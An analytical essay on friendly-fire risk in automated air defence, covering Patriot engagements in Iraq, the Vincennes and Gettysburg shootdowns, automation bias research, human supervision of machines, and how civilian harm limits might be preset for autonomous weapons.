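Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, two of which (18 percent) hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board compares the nine enemy missiles with some 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by a single aircraft), or roughly 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The percentage is high because friendly flights so greatly outnumbered enemy missiles.

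Suppose that F friendly sorties and H enemy missiles come within the system's view. The system fires on each friendly sortie with probability e and on each missile with probability d. On average it will then engage F × e friends and H × d enemies, so

share of engagements that hit friends = (F × e) / (F × e + H × d)

In Iraq, F was 41,000 and H was 9. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties make e about 0.005 percent, and d was 1 because the crews engaged every missile that threatened a defended area. The share of engagements that hit friends is therefore 2 / (2 + 9), or 18 percent. The base rate, the share of hostile objects among all objects a system detects, was only about 0.02 percent. When enemies are that rare, even a very small fraction of the friends can be comparable to them in number.

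The table applies the same error rate to other numbers of sorties and missiles.

| Friendly sorties | Enemy missiles | Friends hit, on average | Share of engagements that hit friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 41,000 | 90 | 2 | 2% |
| 410 | 9 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 410 | 90 | 0.02 | 0.02% |

With 410 sorties and 90 missiles, almost every engagement is correct, although the machine is no more accurate than it was in Iraq. This supports the argument for automatic fire against a saturation attack, where a commander has more to gain from it, but a larger attack does not make friendly aircraft any safer. If 90 missiles come while 41,000 friendly sorties are in the air, the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft falls from 18 to 2 percent, yet the system still shoots down two of them. A crew can use that share to judge how far to trust the label on a particular target, but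 the number of friendly aircraft lost depends on how many are flying and how often the system errs.

To bring the share below 1 percent in Iraq through better accuracy alone, the Army would have had to cut its error rate by a factor of about 22, to no more than one mistake in about 450,000 sorties. The same calculation applies to airliners if F includes civilian flights.

A missing IFF reply is also weak evidence that a contact is hostile when friends far outnumber enemies. If one friendly sortie in a hundred had failed to answer in Iraq, and missiles never answered, there would have been 410 silent friends and nine silent missiles. A contact known only to be silent would have been a friend 98 percent of the time. The crew needs other evidence, such as speed or a launch point, before treating a silent contact as hostile.

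How much other evidence a crew needs depends partly on its orders. UPI describes three standing conditions for firing. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. Riggs reports that Patriots in Iraq were on weapons free. In the 1991 Gulf War they were on weapons hold, according to press reports cited by UPI, and fired at no allied aircraft. Weapons hold might not have saved the Tornado, though, because the Patriot crew believed it was firing in self-defence.

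Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since any aircraft over Iraq was almost by definition American or British. UPI reported Central Command as saying that no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war, so a ban on firing at aircraft would not have exposed the coalition to attack by them. But a ban would not have helped in these two cases, because both crews thought they were firing at missiles. More usefully, Coyle said that if Patriot could not tell a missile from an aircraft, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement.

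### What two mistakes can tell a commander

Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the mistakes were independent and equally likely on every sortie, the usual 95 percent interval would run from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700, a thirtyfold range. For the share of engagements that were mistakes, two out of 11, the interval is about 2 to 52 percent. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the mistakes had related causes and commanders changed the procedures between them.

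The error rate also depends on the denominator. Many of the 41,000 sorties may never have come near a Patriot, which would make the risk to those that did higher than 0.005 percent. The Defense Science Board points out that the 60 fire units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation was much lower. A commander who wants to know the risk of an hour of automatic fire needs a different rate, one for friendly aircraft within range during that hour.

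A more serious difficulty is that the rate describes the machine and its crews together. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. Before the invasion, he was in a command post in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. On the day after White's death, according to his sources, one battery's radar showed fifteen missiles at once. The crew had authority to fire but held back because they did not trust the system. If these accounts are right, people stopped most of the machine's errors, and the figure of two in 41,000 understates the risk of letting the machine fire on every track it labels as a missile.

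The rate is also unlikely to stay the same during an attack. The enemy may jam IFF, and pilots may leave their assigned routes to avoid fire or get a damaged aircraft home. In a 1988 exercise called Green Flag, UPI reports, jamming blocked IFF and radio, and Patriot batteries "fired on" friendly jets half the time when they strayed into zones reserved for missiles. With IFF restored, the figure was 6 percent. These rates apply to aircraft already in the wrong place, so they cannot be compared with the rate per sortie in Iraq, but they suggest that losing IFF and radio can multiply errors about eightfold. With 410 sorties and 90 missiles, friendly engagements would still be only about 0.2 percent of the total after such an increase. With 41,000 sorties, sixteen aircraft would be lost instead of two.

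People also make more mistakes under attack. On the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six aircrew survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suggests that a piloted fighter was responsible rather than a missile battery, and says that Kuwaiti forces were on edge. A machine's error rate should therefore be compared with that of people under the same attack, which is not zero and which nobody seems to have measured well.

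### Undisciplined automation

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked the Army Research Laboratory how his branch had reached the point where such incidents were almost inevitable. Hawley, who reports the laboratory's answer, starts with "undisciplined automation", his term for designers automating whatever they can, and users adopting the result, without enough thought about what is left for people to do. Operators must handle whatever the machine cannot. He says Patriot's designers and testers paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether anyone could be expected to perform them.

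One of these tasks was catching wrong labels. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct the fault, and the findings did not reach operator training or battle procedures. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the fault but never tested that assumption. UPI cites a 1996 National Research Council report that found "unacceptably high levels" of simulated fratricide in a 1993 test in crowded airspace. According to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the Patriot units in Kuwait supporting the Marines. In 2003 the Army therefore had much of the information a reasonable commander needs about a weapon's errors, but it had not reached the people making the decisions.

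Their training made this worse because it consisted largely of drills, and the Army often gave key posts to inexperienced soldiers. An Army board of inquiry called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley describes the result as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. He puts little of the blame on the operators, who did what the Army had taught them.

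One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's engagement logic was adapted from that of Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly there, so F in the formula is close to zero, and a machine that fires at everything resembling a warhead will hardly ever hit a friend. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where the ratio of friends to enemies is very different. Under early guidance, crews were not to use the automatic mode. They began using it in 1991 against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left little time for human decisions. The Army came home with a confidence that was largely misplaced, since congressional auditors later put the interception rate at closer to 9 percent, according to UPI.

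Hawley had warned of all this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some stake in the diagnosis. But the Army's own inquiry made similar criticisms of training, and the Defense Science Board largely agreed with him about the automation. The Board called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly matched to a war with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties.

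### The remedies and their limits

The Defense Science Board recommended four main changes. The Pentagon should repair Mode 4 IFF, which had "performed very poorly" in the war and in many earlier exercises. It should set up safe return corridors for aircraft. It should link Patriot, Aegis and airborne radars so that a battery no longer relies only on its own tracks. And it should give operators more control over each engagement. Corridors reduce the number of friendly aircraft that a battery might mistake for a missile, while the other changes aim to reduce the chance of mistaking each one.

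After White's death, the fastest but cruder response came from the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units and barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. It protected friendly aircraft by giving up much of the protection against missiles, and the coalition was lucky that no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

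After the Tornado's transponder failed without warning the crew, Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was implementing recommendations for an IFF check with controllers after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

The US Army revised Patriot's software and chain of command, and tried a larger command post to replace the two people in a van who had been making engagement decisions. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the test of these changes. Ten years later, he credited the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong and teaching crews to question its classifications. But training was not much longer, soldiers still moved on before they became expert, and the same kinds of incident still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

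A shared air picture has taken longer. Janes describes an Army trial of a network that connected two Patriot radars, two radars of another type and their launchers over a 70-kilometre area. Such a network would have helped the isolated crew that shot down the Tornado. It would help less against an error like the one near Karbala, where batteries that were already exchanging reports reinforced each other's mistake, unless the other sensors can fail in different ways. Allies also have to be connected to the network. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), which campaigns for stronger missile defences, blames the loss of the three F-15Es on a "disconnected national air picture", 21 years after the Defense Science Board identified the same weakness.

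A crew can sometimes reduce the risk of friendly fire by waiting. UPI reports on simulations from the 1990s in which friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile ones did so for at least 90. Crews that held fire for 60 seconds after acquiring a target cut the likelihood of fratricide by 86 percent and let no additional enemy aircraft through. Waiting works well against aircraft and perhaps against slow drones, but a crew with 27 seconds to stop a supersonic missile cannot wait 60. It has to narrow the criteria for firing and clear friendly aircraft from the area before the attack begins.

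## Why a person watching the machine does not remove the risk

The usual remedy for a machine's mistakes is to have a person approve each shot, or at least watch and stop the bad ones. People do catch errors this way, and if the accounts from Iraq in 2003 are right, Patriot crews held fire on most of the false missile tracks they saw. But a supervisor reduces the risk only if they notice the machine's errors in time and do not add too many of their own.

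### How often people catch a machine's errors

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both in 80 students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that announced when something needed attention. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time.

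Experience may not help people much in catching a machine's errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator that showed a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine instruments read normal. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested a task closer to the decision to fire. In two experiments, 558 people saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then had to recall which label one of the images had carried, and a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Accuracy fell from about 70 percent for their first answers to about 50 percent for their final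 ones.

Some of this deference was sensible. A person who is unsure, and thinks the robot may have detected something he missed, should give its assessment some weight. The participants had no way to tell that it was guessing. A ship's crew can be in the same position, since a display usually looks the same whether or not its data are good.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introduction to a new system could make them worse supervisors than no introduction.

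A very reliable machine also makes its supervisor's job harder, because he has to notice errors it almost never makes. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, gave volunteers a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

The volunteers in most of these studies were civilians who faced no danger, so the percentages do not transfer to a ship's crew. But the direction of the effect is fairly consistent, which is a reason to doubt that a supervisor will catch nearly every error. The experiments also mostly test cases in which the machine is wrong and the person goes along with it, whereas in the worst case on record the machine was right.

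### The Vincennes had the correct data

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers had authorised the launch because he believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was coming to attack his ship.

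Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the Navy, compared the crew's testimony with the data the ship's Aegis system had recorded. He found that Aegis had worked as designed.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode 3, which airliners use | Mode 2, which only military aircraft use |

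The mistake about IFF came first. An operator reported a Mode 2 reply with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had pointed his IFF display at the aircraft while it was still near the runway at Bandar Abbas, which was both a military airfield and a civilian airport, and the display did not follow the aircraft as it flew away. Investigators thought he had probably picked up a military aircraft on or near the ground.

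Once someone had called the contact an F-14, the crew began to think it was behaving like an attacking F-14. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. The crew had reason to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and the ship was already in a gunfight. A year earlier, the captain of the frigate USS Stark had failed to defend his ship against an Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles killed 37 of his crew.

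The display made the error easier. Aegis showed the contact's altitude as a number on a small read-out but didn't show whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to remember one number and compare it with the next. Later analysts have suggested another cause, the reuse of a track number. Vincennes and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had each given the airliner a track number. The system merged the two tracks under one number and then reused the other for a distant American aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who called up the old number would have seen data for the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

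The naval analyst Steven Wills, quoted in Texas Standard, is only partly right to draw the lesson that "what you see on the screen can sometimes be deceptive". The screen was hard to read, but the numbers for the airliner were accurate, and some people interpreted the situation correctly. An officer on the Vincennes warned that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged him. On the Sides, Commander David Carlson judged that the aircraft was no threat. He later recalled thinking that the captain of an Aegis cruiser must know something he did not.

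Carlson's deference looks more like automation bias than anything that happened on the Vincennes, where the crew overrode good data from Aegis. An automatic mode using that data might have spared the airliner. The rule imagined earlier, for air tracks below 30 metres and faster than 250 metres per second, would have excluded an Airbus at 12,000 feet and about 195 metres per second, but a rule for engaging attacking aircraft might not have.

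Rogers had under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. That would be a long time against a cruise missile, but the crew spent much of it becoming more certain, wrongly, that the threat was real.

### The Gettysburg lacked data and did not know it

In December 2024, the machine aboard the cruiser Gettysburg failed to identify friendly aircraft. The crew took the missing information as evidence of an attack and shot down an American fighter.

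The cruiser commanded air defence for the warships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Early on 22 December, local time, F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier after American strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis had retaliated sooner than the crew expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes a US official who said that the carrier group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that more drones were reported in the air.

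The Gettysburg then fired two missiles at two of the returning jets within about a minute. The first destroyed a jet whose crew of two had just ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet, according to its pilot. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, Air Force Times reports.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes several problems that occurred at once. The watch was changing in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. A helicopter was landing, so the ship had reduced its radar coverage. The IFF system was malfunctioning, and so was the radar on the aircraft meant to give the group a wider view.

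Some of these faults were old. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators on "frequent" IFF problems, including stale data and replies that the ship's other systems did not match to the right aircraft. Link 16, the data link that aircraft and ships use to share their positions, had been getting worse for weeks. That evening it failed completely for about three hours and came back about two hours before the shots. Nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. According to The Washington Times (2025), the operators who had just come on watch did not know IFF was malfunctioning.

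The machine labelled the two jets "unknown", and people decided they were cruise missiles. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains how that label could lead to that decision. When under attack, he writes, the group's ships had to shoot anything they had not positively identified as friendly. That rule is close to the "weapons free" condition that Patriots had in Iraq, and it makes "unknown" nearly equivalent to "hostile". Observers on the cruiser also believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed, so they had no innocent explanation for a contact coming towards the group.

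Eyer wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on people he does not name, so his details should be treated with caution. He says the ship's missile system queries every target before firing and will not fire at one that returns the encrypted friendly reply. If so, the system was also meant to be a check on the crew. But replies were getting stuck in the software, and the fault that left the jets unidentified on the screen could also have disabled this check. He adds that one operator had received a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landing, and that another recognised the jet by its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the message never got through.

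The investigators' published findings support the broad picture, if not each of these details. According to The Washington Times, they found "multiple data points" from which the crew should have known the aircraft were friendly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that they faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is automation bias by omission, because the crew trusted IFF and Link 16 to mark friendly aircraft and so treated an unmarked aircraft as an enemy.

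A person in the strike group could have vetoed the engagement, but this safeguard also failed. After a call of "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. Both missiles had finished their flights well before then. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators thought that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. They also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's phrase for speaking up insistently when a colleague is about to make a mistake.

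People are less likely to do that with colleagues they hardly know. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser's crew had taken no part in planning that night's strikes and did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return.

The Navy has since spent over $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. An officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions training, backup and cohesion but not the faulty equipment. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that the equipment worked and the crew was at fault.

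### What the investigators wrote about the captain

Press accounts differ on the wording of the main finding against the captain. The Aviationist, Breaking Defense, Task & Purpose and The Washington Times all quote the investigators as calling his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", while TWZ quotes them as calling it "neither responsible nor prudent". "Reasonable" is probably correct, since four outlets agree on it, but the Navy's summary omits the sentence, so it can't be used to check the wording.

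TWZ and Business Insider give different versions of another sentence. TWZ has "the decision to shoot was wrong" given everything the captain could have known, while Business Insider has "the decisions to shoot were wrong", which would cover both missiles.

The difference between "reasonable" and "responsible" matters a little, because "reasonable" also appears in the legal test for commanders. The investigators were judging how an officer had run his ship, not applying the law of war, but their reasoning is still useful for the legal test. They judged the captain against everything available to him, including the state of his equipment and the proficiency of his crew, and found that he could have understood and mitigated the problems with both. They accepted that he had "low situational awareness" and that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had constrained him, but his honest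 belief that he was shooting at a missile did not make the shot reasonable.

### People make the same mistake without the machine

People and software may both have contributed to the Gettysburg friendly-fire incident. The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 may show how people do with less help from software. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*, the pilot of one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles at the jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

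The evidence for this is incomplete. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that the newspaper had three sources familiar with the first findings, but that Reuters could not verify their account. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six aircrew suggested heat-seeking missiles with small warheads, fired from behind. That fits a fighter better than a large ground-based missile. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that by late September, Congressional Research Service data listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses. Neither government appears to have published the result of the investigation.

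If the account is right, the pilot did not follow the procedure the former US pilot described, which is to query the other aircraft by IFF and go and look at it if it gives no friendly reply. An F-15E has two tail fins and is hard to mistake for a drone in daylight. But an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, and a source told the Journal that Kuwaiti radar had shown the jets flying towards Kuwaiti forces, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot*. It is not clear whether the American jets had IFF switched on.

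Another ship in the Red Sea campaign had fired at a friendly aircraft before the Gettysburg did. In February 2024 a German warship fired at an American Reaper drone, which survived because of a technical malfunction on the ship, Business Insider reports.

These cases show that people under attack misidentify aircraft, but not how often. Mistaken shootdowns make the news far more often than correct decisions to hold fire. On the night the Gettysburg fired at two friendly aircraft, its group also destroyed four real attackers, so a third of the six engagements were mistakes. But that was the worst night of the campaign. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023. If the Navy had fired once in response to each attempt, two mistakes would be about 1 percent of its engagements.

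A fair comparison with the machine requires the same attackers, friendly aircraft and equipment faults. The Navy could partly achieve this by replaying the recorded data from such incidents through Aegis in its automatic modes to see which contacts it would have fired at. The result would depend on the doctrine statements loaded. A Super Hornet coming in to land is slow, so a rule written for fast missiles might well have ignored it, but a rule loose enough to catch slow drones might have treated it as a target.

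A supervisor also lets some real missiles through, and these have to be counted against the friendly aircraft he saves. Suppose an automatic defence would fire at ten friendly aircraft over a campaign, and that a supervisor stops eight of those shots but wrongly stops, or delays too long, 5 percent of the shots at real missiles. He saves eight aircraft however many missiles the enemy fires, but he lets through an average of about half a missile if there are nine and 20 if there are 400, and each one that gets through might sink a ship. So a supervisor who is clearly worth having in a quiet campaign may do more harm than good in a heavy one, even if his skill does not change. In a saturation attack his skill would also get worse, because targets would be waiting for his decision.

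### What a supervisor needs

The most obvious requirement is time. Someone who must approve each shot needs enough time to consider every decision waiting for him. Someone with a veto needs to notice the error and get an order to the right console before the missile launches. On the Gettysburg, getting the order through took longer than the whole incident. But the Vincennes crew had minutes and used them badly, so extra time helps only if new information arrives or someone can reconsider what is already known.

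That information also has to be independent of whatever misled the machine. Suppose a machine wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as hostile, and a supervisor misses one wrong label in ten. If his mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, they will fire on one friendly aircraft in 10,000. But if half of the machine's errors come from a broken IFF receiver, and the supervisor relies on the same receiver and so catches none of those, the rate is about one in 1,800. A second supervisor using that receiver would hardly improve it. For the Gettysburg, a radio call to the carrier's landing controllers, who were expecting the jets, would have been a far better check than another look at the screen.

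Training has to include cases in which the system is wrong, because general instruction about AI does not seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Some received chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73 percent, against 85 percent for doctors whose advice contained no errors. The trial had no untrained doctors, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not stop the wrong advice from lowering scores. Crews also need practice with the people who will be on the radio, so that a junior officer who thinks a contact is friendly will keep saying so until the captain answers.

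Finally, the supervisor has to know when the system is failing. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied almost the same problem as the Gettysburg's, but on land. Their 24 participants had to decide whether to shoot at soldiers in a simulation, using an aid that recognised friends by their transponders and reported everyone else as "unknown". The researchers varied how often "unknown" meant an enemy. Participants who were told how reliable the aid was relied on it more appropriately than those who had to work it out themselves.

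To judge a contact that gives no IFF reply, an operator needs to know whether IFF is working. In a hypothetical case, ten friendly jets are returning to a carrier while two enemy missiles approach, and a contact does not reply. If IFF is working and 99 percent of friendly jets answer, the expected number of silent jets is 0.1, so the probability that the contact is a missile is about 95 percent. If IFF has failed completely, all ten jets are silent and the probability is about 17 percent. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an operator who does not know about the fault will be confident that the contact is a missile and will probably be wrong.

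Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the fleet, wrote when he signed off on the Gettysburg investigation that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group. He thought an accurate assessment would have inspired "a questioning attitude". Although the Navy took many months to repair the software, someone could have told the oncoming watch in less than a minute that IFF was unreliable and that jets were still on their way back.

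## How expected civilian harm is estimated and which part a machine can do

Even a weapon that identifies every target correctly can kill bystanders, because blast and fragments spread beyond the target. Before a planned American strike, analysts estimate how many civilians the attack would kill or injure, and a commander judges whether that harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. When a weapon chooses its own target after launch, nobody can make that estimate or judgement for the particular target. Software can probably do much of the estimating, but a person still has to judge whether the harm is excessive, and must do so earlier, knowing only roughly what the weapon will find.

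### How the American method works

The US military calls the procedure collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) describes it and the rules for listing places, such as hospitals, that forces may not normally attack. Analysts need to know what the target is, how the force would attack it and with which weapon, how accurate and powerful that weapon is, how sturdy the nearby buildings are, and how many people are likely to be inside them.

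Analysts work through up to five levels, each of which uses more information and usually shrinks the area of concern. At the first, they check that the target is valid and draw a deliberately large danger area around it. At the second, they consider the target's size and the general class of weapon, and at the third, the particular warhead and fuze. At the fourth, they assess how well nearby buildings would withstand the blast and consider ways to reduce the harm, such as a delayed fuze that lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes. If civilians are still at risk, they estimate casualties at the fifth level from the likely number of occupants by day and by night. Analysts who find nothing civilian inside the danger area can normally stop early.

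In an invented example, thirty houses stand inside the initial danger area around an ammunition store, but only two remain at risk if the attacker uses a smaller bomb and a delayed fuze. If five people sleep in each house and the blast would kill a fifth of them, the estimate for a night attack is 2 × 5 × 0.2 = 2 deaths. If only one person per house is at home during the day, the estimate falls to 0.4, which is a reason to attack by day.

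The estimate determines who must approve the attack, according to *Out of the Loop* by Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers then at the US Naval War College. The more harm analysts expect, the more senior that commander must be. The estimate does not settle whether the attack is lawful, and the commander makes the proportionality judgement. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites two past cut-offs that the legal scholar Gregory McNeal found in leaked documents and testimony. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the decision went to the defense secretary or the president when the estimate reached 30 civilian deaths. In Afghanistan in 2008, decisions on strikes in cities reportedly went as high as the defense secretary when the estimate reached 35.

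These cut-offs were never legal limits. Whether an attack is lawful also depends on how much the target matters, so an attack expected to kill five civilians could be unlawful and one expected to kill 40 could be lawful. The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, told the publication that having such a figure makes commanders discuss how much civilian harm they would accept. The Pentagon replied that its estimates are rigorous and that it routinely updates the method using analysis of past strikes.

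This approval system is designed for estimates made before launch. If a weapon makes its own estimate in flight and the figure exceeds its commander's authority, then without a working link it cannot refer the decision to a general. Whoever sets the weapon's harm limit should therefore make it no higher than the harm they could have approved themselves.

The published rules may also be out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) issued a later edition that is at least partly public, but the next one was classified. A syllabus for the analysts' five-day course, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026), cites a July 2024 edition.

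### What the estimate leaves out

The method counts only people whom analysts expect to find near the target, so it omits those whose presence they cannot predict, such as passing drivers or a family walking down the street. It also leaves out secondary explosions. In the example above, the ammunition could blow up and destroy all thirty houses, but the estimate would still be two deaths.

A more serious omission is the chance that analysts have misidentified the target. They check its identity at the start, then treat it as certain for the rest of the calculation. Suppose they believe that ten people in a house are running an enemy command post, and expect a strike to kill all ten and one neighbour. If there is a 20 percent chance that the ten are a family, the expected number of civilian deaths is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, but the official estimate would be 1.

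The model may overestimate or underestimate civilian harm. Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating it, which could correct systematic underestimates and free commanders from unfounded worries about civilian casualties. Recalibration would require reliable counts of the dead after strikes, which are hard to get when the attacker has nobody on the ground.

### Dividing the judgement

Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, divides the proportionality judgment into three tasks to work out which of them a machine could do. The tasks are to estimate the expected civilian harm, assess the military advantage, and decide whether the harm is excessive in relation to that advantage. Zając mainly argues that one person need not do all three. A general already relies on analysts to estimate the harm, and a pilot on a planned strike relies on the general to assess the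 advantage and decide whether the harm is excessive.

Zając would give the harm estimate to software because predicting the effects of a blast is "physics, not ethics". A pilot who wants the strike to go ahead may also shade the estimate downwards, a motive that software lacks. This is convincing for blast and fragments but less so for occupancy, because the number of displaced relatives who have moved into a house can't be calculated from physics. Someone has to collect that information and keep it current.

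Zając argues that the estimate should also include indirect deaths. If an attack on a bridge cuts power to a city, people may die because they cannot call an ambulance. A weapon would not understand this link, but military staffs could load it with a list of power stations, waterworks and similar sites, with restrictions on attacks near them.

People would do the other two parts before the attack. Officers who understand the wider plan would decide how much harm would be excessive for a particular target, and the weapon would attack only if its own estimate of the harm stayed below that limit. Their judgement would go out of date, sooner for some targets than for others. A rail link will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, but a building can stop being the key to the enemy's defence within an hour.

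For targets that nobody has located in advance, Zając proposes that commanders decide every few days how many civilian deaths the destruction of a typical tank would justify in a given sector. Critics call this a "price tag". Zając points out that soldiers already make rough judgements of this kind. A tank crew knows that an enemy tank is dangerous and that destroying it will leave the enemy with one fewer, but it rarely knows how that will affect the campaign.

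The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso objects that price tags turn a moral judgement into counting, and cites Louise Doswald-Beck's remark that nobody can say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that no exact number exists but thinks reasonable people can agree on bounds. In most circumstances, they would accept one civilian death to destroy a tank and reject a hundred. That range is wide, and the weapon must be given a single number. Another scholar proposes sorting harm and advantage into marginal, moderate and substantial, but people would still disagree about what "moderate" means. If people agree only about the low end, the safest course is to set the limit there.

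### Presetting a conservative limit

Schmitt and Thurnher had already proposed this. A person would set the weapon's maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target, and in their example the limit for an enemy tank is one civilian death. They think this would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. Because the weapon cannot assess how much a particular tank matters, the limit must be either very conservative or adjustable. If the war reaches a stage where destroying a tank no longer justifies any civilian deaths, the commander should not use a weapon whose limit is fixed at one.

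Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, is somewhat stricter and says that operators must be able to adjust the limits to suit the phase of the war and the area. Both articles also describe possible weapons that would adjust their own limits using preset rules. Such a weapon might accept more civilian harm when it finds several tanks together, because each tank is more dangerous in a group, and less when a tank is driving away from the front.

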